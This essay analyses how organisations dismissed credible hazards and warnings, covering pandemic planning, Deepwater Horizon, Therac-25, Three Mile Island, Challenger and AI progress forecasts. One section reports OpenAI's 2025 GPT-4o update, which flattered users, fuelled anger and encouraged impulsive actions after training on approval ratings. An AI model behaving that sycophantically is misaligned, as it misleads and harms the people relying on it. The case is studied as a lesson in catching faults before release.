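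Covid-19, caused by another coronavirus, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Planning for influenza had some use, because any severe pandemic fills hospitals and keeps staff at home. But the government virtually abandoned its influenza strategy the first time it had to use it, and it had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could quickly expand. The risk assessments had repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for this plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

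Several witnesses and departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", a catastrophe too far outside experience to be reasonably foreseen. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS, a related disease, had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, including one on the scale of a pandemic, and calls leaving it out "a fundamental error". An inquiry can easily find a disaster foreseeable in hindsight, but this finding relies on two outbreaks that planners knew about before 2019. Hallett accepts that it was rational to plan for an influenza pandemic and a small SARS-like outbreak, but not to exclude other possibilities.

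Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. She said the system was designed to build capabilities that the government could adapt quickly, though it could only adapt capabilities it already had. She also said her staff "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. But one more scenario, for a new disease other than influenza that spreads as easily, would have filled the largest gap. Her argument would be stronger against a demand for 50 scenarios.

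The government's 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios. Hallett welcomes the change but considers it unfinished. She wants planners to use ranges of scenarios and give less weight to likelihood.

### Worst cases in the Gulf of Mexico

American environmental law once had a rule against this kind of exclusion. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, told agencies to describe the worst case and say how probable it was whenever they lacked information "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" (Fitzgerald, 1992, *The Rise and Fall of Worst Case Analysis*). According to Houck (2010), in *Worst Case and the DEEPWATER HORIZON Blowout*, the Council wanted to stop agencies from using uncertainty to hide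 unpleasant possibilities.

Opponents replied that people could invent endless worst cases, and that studying them took effort away from likely harms. They also thought the analysis made projects look bad even when the danger was remote. In 1986 the Council replaced the rule with a duty to consider "reasonably foreseeable" impacts. The new rule still covered low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis, but it dropped the phrase "worst case". In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not require worst-case analysis. Campaigners then had much less to enforce in court. Under the old rule, judges had made the Army Corps of Engineers consider an "unlikely" tanker spill in Galveston Bay, Texas, and a large spill happened there a few years later.

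The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased and regulated offshore drilling, knew about blowouts, in which oil and gas escape uncontrollably from a well. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) describes how the agency's reviews treated them. In 2000 MMS estimated about seven blowouts for every 1,000 wells started, and later noted that most spilled no oil. It also estimated that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days, and called for more research into the consequences. It then concluded that an accidental release on the sea floor was "a very low-probability event" and that drilling decisions did not need to wait for the research.

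The Gulf's record was weak evidence that a major deepwater blowout was unlikely. MMS pointed out that none had occurred, but companies had started only 901 deepwater wells there between 1971 and 1995. If the true rate were one major blowout in 300 wells, there would be a 5 per cent chance of none in 901. At that rate, the 3,754 wells started by 2010 would be expected to produce about a dozen.

In 2007 MMS published two larger reviews, which relied heavily on past spills. It expected oil from deepwater wells to break down before reaching the shore, with "minimal" effects. Houck adds that one review forecast total spills of 400 to 21,000 barrels over 40 years and assumed that a complete loss of control would last half a day, although MMS had estimated months seven years earlier.

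When BP applied to drill its Macondo well, MMS used a categorical exclusion, a shortcut for activities that normally have no significant environmental effect. Its staff didn't analyze a possible spill at the site because earlier reviews had covered spills. BP's plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Another MMS office compared this figure with BP's cleanup plan, but the environmental reviews never included the figure. Multiplying it by the 60 to 120 days in the 2000 study would have given a total of 10 to 19 million barrels.

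On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working on the well, killing 11 people. Oil flowed for almost three months. Houck puts the total at 189 million gallons, or 4.5 million barrels, which is more than 200 times the highest figure in the 40-year forecast but less than half the low end of the 10-to-19-million-barrel range.

Houck blames the 1986 change for much of this, but he is not a neutral witness because he had written to the Council to oppose it. Glicksman (2011), in *Throwing Precaution to the Wind*, also blames the missing worst-case analysis, along with the abuse of categorical exclusions and reliance on the industry's flawed assumptions. But the old rule might not have prevented the disaster, since a 1980 review found that agencies rarely complied with it. Two other laws still required worst-case planning for offshore oil, but they didn't ensure that companies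 prepared seriously. BP's response plan named a wildlife expert who had died four years earlier.

After the spill, the Council on Environmental Quality recommended that MMS analyse low-probability catastrophic spills in its reviews and reconsider its categorical exclusions. The government reorganised and renamed the agency, which promised to use the recommendations as a guide. None of the seven recommendations restored the worst-case rule.

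### Would a lower cutoff have helped?

A lower cutoff is the obvious remedy, but it would not have worked in every case.

| Excluded scenario | Main fault | Would a lower cutoff have kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | Likelihood ranked above impact | Yes |
| Tsunami above 10 metres | Wrong scientific model | Only if very low |
| Coronavirus pandemic | One scenario stood for many | Probably not |
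| Deepwater blowout | Likelihood ranked above impact, by people with an interest in the answer | Perhaps |

American regulators knew about core melts and deepwater blowouts and dismissed them as improbable. A probability cutoff that was lower for larger possible losses would have kept core melts in the environmental reviews. It might have kept blowouts too, if the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had not also assumed that spilled oil would do little damage.

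At Fukushima, the estimated probability was probably too low. In 2006 TEPCO made a trial calculation that put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million, although it did not treat this as the real frequency. If giant waves came once in 1,000 years, as the Sendai deposits suggested, and only one in ten of them exceeded 10 metres at the plant, the yearly chance would have been one in 10,000, or 10 to 100 times the trial figure. A team that discarded scenarios below one in 50,000 a year would have dropped this one using the trial figure and kept it using the higher estimate.

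A lower cutoff would have made less difference in Britain, because planners assumed that influenza already represented other pandemics. Grouping scenarios is safe only if the same protection works for all of them. Britain's influenza plan assumed widespread infection, so it could not serve as a plan to contain a new disease. MMS similarly used past spills to represent future ones.

The incentive to dismiss risks was clearest in the Gulf. A former regional director of MMS said his orders were to "expedite" drilling. BP had invested $39 billion in exploration over three years and $20 million in research on preventing and responding to accidents. TEPCO also had an incentive, because it would have had to pay for any defences it found necessary. But many seismologists with no money at stake shared its stated reasoning, so self-interest is hard to separate from honest error. The British officials'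 filter also failed, though they had little to gain beyond a lighter workload.

### The missing count

These cases show how filters fail, but not how often. They are well known because the excluded disasters happened, and nobody has counted the excluded scenarios that never happened. If planners around the world excluded 1,000 independent scenarios, each with a true probability of one in 10,000 a year, about four would happen in 40 years. Four disasters between 1979 and 2020 therefore do not prove that planners generally set their cutoffs too high.

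The better evidence that excluding a scenario was a mistake is what people could have known beforehand, such as the tsunami deposits, the earlier coronavirus outbreaks and the months needed to stop a deepwater blowout. The evidence against the Class 9 policy is weaker, because in 1979 nobody had a reliable estimate of how often reactor cores would melt.

To measure how often filters fail, researchers would need complete lists of the scenarios organisations dropped, including lists from organisations that never had a disaster. Oroville's list of 31 failures is a rare complete one, and two of those failures happened within three years. But the two shared a cause, and journalists looked for the list only after the spillways failed.

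## Why were reports of real hazards dismissed?

Planners usually exclude a scenario before anything like it has happened, but people also dismiss reports of things that have already gone wrong. For example, a patient leaves a radiotherapy room with burns, and the manufacturer replies that its machine cannot burn anyone. The manufacturer is applying a plausibility filter to evidence. This can be especially harmful because such a report may be the last chance to correct an earlier mistake.

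### "Not possible"

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. The machine's maker, the Canadian state company AECL, had built its previous model with separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were wrong. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection.

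AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion, but justified neither figure. They assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining errors out of the analysis, so the probabilities covered only failures of the computer's hardware.

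The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. He later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

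After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the position of the machine's turntable, changed the design, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (100,000-fold). Yet it told the American regulator that it could not be firm about the cause, so it could not have known how much safer the change had made the machine.

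Hospital staff still believed the claimed 100,000-fold improvement in safety. In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment. The staff considered her chemotherapy and the trays that shaped the beam as possible causes, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also wrote to AECL. Leveson and Turner recount that a supervisor there replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases, although AECL already knew about the one in Hamilton. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of the claimed improvement and the new safety devices.

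Each denial made the next one easier, because every new report then looked like the first of its kind. AECL had not accepted that its machine injured the Marietta patient, and it had blamed the Hamilton accident on a switch it had since modified.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The program needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a change made during that time. One part of the software then moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, which need a current about 100 times as strong. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to continue, as she usually did after a pause. The patient died five months later. Simulations suggested that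 he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. One reportedly said it could not overdose a patient, and they suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

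The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 themselves, which required typing fast. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained this.

The Therac-20, the previous model, turned out to contain the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, the machine had been blowing fuses whenever a new class of students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. Its years of safe treatment were evidence that those circuits worked, but did not show that the software was safe.

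### A memo without an owner

AECL's staff answered the reports they received, but a warning before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had no effect even though no one rejected it.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Pressure in the cooling system fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure. Operators who relied on that level could conclude that the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply when it was needed. Operators at Three Mile Island, which had the same make of reactor, did this during the 1979 accident.

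Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, asked for more precise instructions to operators. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that this warning could have prevented it, but "fell between the cracks". In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a report raising a similar concern. The manufacturer took nine months to respond and never told its other customers. According to the commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions.

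The same type of valve had also stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, but the company did not inform its customers or stress the danger in its training. One had stuck at Three Mile Island a year earlier. The plant then installed an indicator light, but it showed only that the control room had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. This added to the confusion in 1979.

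Even a better-addressed memo might not have reached the right person. At Three Mile Island, technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from other plants, with no instructions on how to do it. Their summaries could take months to reach the right person, and the reviewer in the training department might not get to them for several more months. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The President's Commission also found that no group at the utility was specifically responsible for handling employees' safety concerns.

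Nobody had judged the scenario in the Babcock & Wilcox memo too unlikely, so a lower plausibility cutoff would not have changed how the memo was handled. The company needed to assign someone to decide whether the engineer was right and set a deadline for the answer.

### Twenty-four safe flights

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

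The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a test showed that pressure opened the joint instead of tightening it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. In 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with an O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. At one stage they argued that worst-case erosion would reach 0.090 inches and that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches of erosion, a margin of about 5 per cent.

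The leak check made the damage more common. Technicians pumped gas into the joints to check that the O-rings sealed, and higher test pressures blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As they raised the pressure in steps, the share of flights with O-ring problems in the nozzle joint rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88. Managers knew about the connection but wanted to be sure that the leak check worked.

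On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in one nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas also damaged the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve the problem or justify each flight. He then waived it for every flight, including Challenger's. In December, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a repair. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff recorded the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy later called an error.

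The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticized the reasoning behind the waivers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion on one flight was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. He argued that the bridge would have no safety factor, because the beam was not meant to crack.

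The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the process the normalization of deviance. People gradually accept a departure from the design that they would have refused at the start, because each step is only slightly worse than the last and has an official justification. In Vaughan's account, the managers were mostly following NASA's rules, not knowingly risking lives. This explanation fits the waivers well, but it applies less easily to the managers higher up, who had not heard enough about the damage to become used to it. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, three senior officials did not know about the launch constraint or the six earlier waivers.

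Past flights were also weaker evidence of safety than people thought. If each launch had a one-in-100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 79 per cent. Even at one in 25, it would be 38 per cent. People could not tell from 24 successes whether the risk was one in 100 or one in 100,000.

Those were roughly the limits of the estimates Feynman heard for the loss of a shuttle and its crew, with working engineers at the high end and management at the low end. At one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. But the engineers did not all agree either. For failures of the main engines, Feynman reported these figures:

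| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were over 30 times as optimistic as Marshall's, so technical training was evidently not enough to make them agree. Rocketdyne was also the manufacturer, and its engineers had a product to defend.

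The day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at liftoff. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and gas had blown past the seals on that flight. Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F, but its management reversed the advice over its engineers' objections.

The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights out of 24 would include the four coldest would be about one in 300. Someone could have done this calculation that night, so the engineers had a stronger case than the managers' comparison suggested.

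### When the numbers looked good

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

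Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the model, partly to catch problems that automated tests miss. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of these testers said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than a few people's impressions and released the update. A week later, it described that decision as "the wrong call".

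None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the testers had not named it, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The testers' warning was much vaguer than the memo at Babcock & Wilcox, but good scores on other tests could not refute it because those tests did not measure sycophancy.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other measures of what users preferred. OpenAI had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings during training, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would likely do well on such a test for that reason, so the good result was weak evidence that the training had gone right.

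OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and block releases over bad behaviour even when it could not measure the problem perfectly. Its Preparedness Framework, published the previous month, uses a different standard and tracks only measurable dangers.

The weight to give a tester's unease depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI gives no figure for this. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers object to 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the good ones. An objection would then raise the chance of a serious fault from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent. That would justify taking another week to find out what bothered the testers, though not abandoning the update.

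### Clearer afterwards

Investigators who know the outcome can pick out the memo that mattered, but the people who received it had to find it among all the others. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made this argument in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, the evidence that points to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. American officials had many signals of the 1941 Japanese attack, but they also had evidence that fitted other expectations, such as an attack elsewhere or sabotage in Hawaii.

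A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. At one Therac-25 clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, according to Leveson and Turner. Most malfunctions on these machines posed no danger to patients, and the manual did not explain the codes. This helps explain why the operator in Tyler pressed the key to continue. Some of the blame also belongs to the designers of a machine that raised so many meaningless alarms.

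Knowing an outcome also makes people judge it to have been more likely, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the events had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

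Official inquiries are susceptible to the same bias. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Challenger inquiry as finding that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". Yet Feynman found that standards had declined similarly for the shuttle's main engines. Turbine blades had cracked, and NASA had loosened its rules until only a complete fracture counted as a failure. All three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but if one had exploded, investigators would have found the records of cracked blades and wondered how anyone had missed the danger.

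Some dismissals were unjustified even given what people knew at the time. AECL's letter to Yakima was misleading when the company sent it, because AECL already knew about Hamilton. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his vice president six months before the Challenger launch that if a joint between booster segments failed in the way the nozzle joint had, the result could be "loss of human life". He named the part and the mechanism, and asked for a team to fix it. TEPCO's calculation of a wave higher than its plant, made three years before the tsunami struck, was similarly specific. By contrast, the GPT-4o testers' phrase "slightly off" could have meant almost anything until users found out what was wrong.

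### Can a sound warning be recognised in advance?

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy tried to answer this in *Warnings* (2017). They studied experts whose predictions of disaster had gone unheeded, including people who warned about Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They then proposed a set of signs, in four groups, that people may be wrongly ignoring a warning. A few of them fit the cases here:

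| What to examine | A sign that people may be wrongly ignoring a warning | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it seems to have happened before | AECL told Yakima that it knew of no similar injury |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible for acting | The Babcock & Wilcox memo "fell between the cracks" |
| The person giving it | A proven expert who argues from data | Boisjoly relied on damage to seals from earlier flights |
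| The critics | They have a stake in the warning being wrong | AECL was defending its own machine |

Some of the signs are evidence about the danger, while others explain why people might ignore a sound warning. An expert who argues from data is more likely to be right than a stranger with a hunch. The lack of a precedent or of a responsible official might lead people to ignore a sound warning, but an unsound one can have the same features. If anything, the lack of a precedent is a reason for more doubt.

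Clarke and Eddy drew the signs from warnings that came true, and did not score a comparable set of false ones. Their cases therefore show that correct warnings often have these signs, but not how often false warnings do. The swine flu scare of 1976 suggests that many false warnings could have them too, since that warning also came from qualified scientists who could point to real cases. A fair test would have raters score every warning filed in an organisation over several years without knowing the outcomes.

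A quick test of a warning can make it unnecessary to judge the person who gives it. Ten months before the second accident in Tyler, Tim Still first asked AECL whether its beam could malfunction. Within two days of that accident, Hager and the operator had reproduced the fault, and AECL had measured the overdose on its own machine.

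## How well do people judge failures they have never seen?

Planners who screen a list of possible failures usually have no record of how often each one happens, so they have to rely on what they already know and how easily they can picture the failure. Psychologists have studied both habits since the 1970s, and more recently researchers have compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened.

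Connell and Keane, the psychologists who define plausibility as consistency with past experience, divide the judgement into two stages. A person first works out what a scenario describes and then checks how well it fits their knowledge, according to *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023). Most people find it plausible that a bottle rolls off a shelf and smashes, because they have seen fragile things fall and break. They find it hard to accept that the bottle melts on the floor, although this could happen in a metal room heated like an oven. So a reviewer may reject a real danger because they have never come across the conditions that produce it.

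Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a way it could happen, a mental shortcut they called the simulation heuristic. Experience limits what people can imagine. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates reported that people on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on future losses (recounted in *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). TEPCO did much the same when it took the 1960 tsunami as the highest wave its plant would face.

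People overestimate memorable dangers. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of an American civic group estimated yearly deaths from 41 causes. They estimated 183 deaths from botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, when the real number was about two, and about 1,500 from diabetes, which killed nearly 39,000. News coverage may be partly responsible. Two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

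### Testing a story one step at a time

Klein and colleagues propose that people build a story from a starting state to an end state and imagine each transition in turn. If the causes they know about seem enough to produce it, they move on. If not, they look for more information, make an assumption, or find a reason to distrust the evidence that doesn't fit. When this becomes too strained, they give up the story and try another. They stop adding detail once the story feels plausible enough.

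In 1988 the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. Each story conflicted with some of the data. On this account, the captain rejected the airliner story because he found its contradictions harder to explain away. His ship shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian passenger jet.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 illustrates how a false belief can make real evidence look implausible. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched off. According to Klein and colleagues, the manufacturer had led crews to believe that the aircraft could not stall, and the pilot apparently did not know that this protection had been lost along with the autopilot. He kept climbing. A stall warning sounded, then stopped because the plane had become so slow that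 the system discarded the speed reading. When the other pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. The plane fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Other accounts attribute the crash more to the pilot's inadequate training.

The model is a hypothesis drawn from the 23 cases, and nobody has yet tested it on new ones. The team did not choose the cases systematically, and Klein alone reviewed them, trying to imagine himself in the place of the people involved. Most of the cases also concern events that had already begun or finished. Still, the model suggests one way a screening meeting can go wrong. If everyone finds "the rock is sound, so the spillway will hold" easy to accept, nobody notices a gap in the reasoning or looks for the geological map.

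### What the diagram leaves out

In a 1978 paper, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list of hazards is incomplete. They gave students a fault tree, the kind of diagram AECL drew for the Therac-25, showing why a car might not start. One group saw the full version, which had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with only three of the six main branches. In the instructions, the researchers warned every group that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

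The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. To allow for the missing causes, people with a shortened diagram needed to move those causes' share into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report that they did not, and also give results for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" on the shortened diagram |
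|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people with a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A safety team with an incomplete list may therefore attribute too much of the risk to the listed hazards and think the whole system is safer than it is.

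When the same branches were missing, the students made about 16 per cent of the necessary adjustment and the mechanics about 41 per cent, so it seems a little harsh of Slovic and colleagues to call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

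Part of the participants' error may have been reasonable. Someone who sees a professional-looking diagram can sensibly assume that it includes the main causes. That assumption is safe in everyday life but risky in a safety review, where the reviewers are supposed to check the list. In 1975, a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. An analysis that treated the five systems as independent would have left out that possibility.

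### Why added detail can make a story seem likelier

A detailed scenario cannot be more probable than a general one that includes it. For example, a lorry fire that floods a city is only one of the ways the city might flood. But Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that people often judge the detailed scenario more likely. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates on average.

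The two sets of answers cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. The detailed story may have seemed too likely because it was easy to picture. Or the first group may have estimated too low because, as in the car experiment, they overlooked a possible cause, in this case an invasion. The written scenario would then have corrected an omission.

Later work shows that people overestimate combinations. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked participants for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event. This standard is lenient, because if each event has a one-in-ten chance, all three will happen one time in 1,000. A person who answered one in ten would meet the standard and still overestimate the probability by a factor of 100.

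A team using a filter can therefore make both kinds of error in the same meeting. Suppose a company drops any scenario it thinks has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. A sabotage plot has a one-in-4,000 chance, but it makes such a good story that the team overestimates its chance fivefold, at one in 800, and keeps it. Causes missing from the list have a combined chance of one in 500. If the team underrates them as badly as the students with the first shortened diagram did, it will put them at about one in 1,700 and drop them.

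Moving the cutoff cannot fix this, because the team has ranked the smaller danger above the larger one. Any cutoff that keeps the larger danger will also keep the smaller one. It would help to estimate the probability of each step of the sabotage plot separately and multiply them, as long as the team allows for steps that share a cause. Somebody also has to search for the missing causes.

### When people are sure

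People who dismiss a scenario often sound certain, so it matters how often people are wrong when they feel certain. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 per cent of the time, which would have justified odds of only 9 to 1. A 20-minute lecture on probability made people's odds somewhat more accurate.

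Engineers can be overconfident in their own field, much as ordinary people are when answering quiz questions. In 1976 two researchers asked seven internationally known specialists in soil and foundations how high an embankment could be before its clay base gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the specialists had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, all seven would miss about one time in 128. They were all judging the same embankment, so one surprising feature of the clay could have misled them all. The members of a review panel could be misled together in the same way, because they also tend to look at the same site.

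### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI provide a newer check on how people judge events without precedent. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and the developments that might lead to them. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

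In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, against 24.6 per cent for the specialists. The same improvement in AI models lay behind all four results, so they don't count as four independent mistakes. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on such tests.

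The participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated some new technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or slow trends that continued. A safety team that dismissed every unusual failure would also have an excellent record in most years, even though it would miss the one that mattered.

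### Eight months of progress in under three weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of more than 330 AI specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked about the longest software task an AI model would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median specialist expected 3.4 hours by December and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited a model called Mythos with 3 hours and 6 minutes (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

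Mathematics surprised people even more. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In a late 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median specialist on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents that solves one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

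The wording of the panel's question made it harder to forecast. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2 per cent chance for 2027 but 40 per cent for 2030. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepted the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland's 2 per cent forecast will probably score very well, since the institute cannot accept the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028. But a safety team needs to know when AI gains an ability, which may be years before official recognition.

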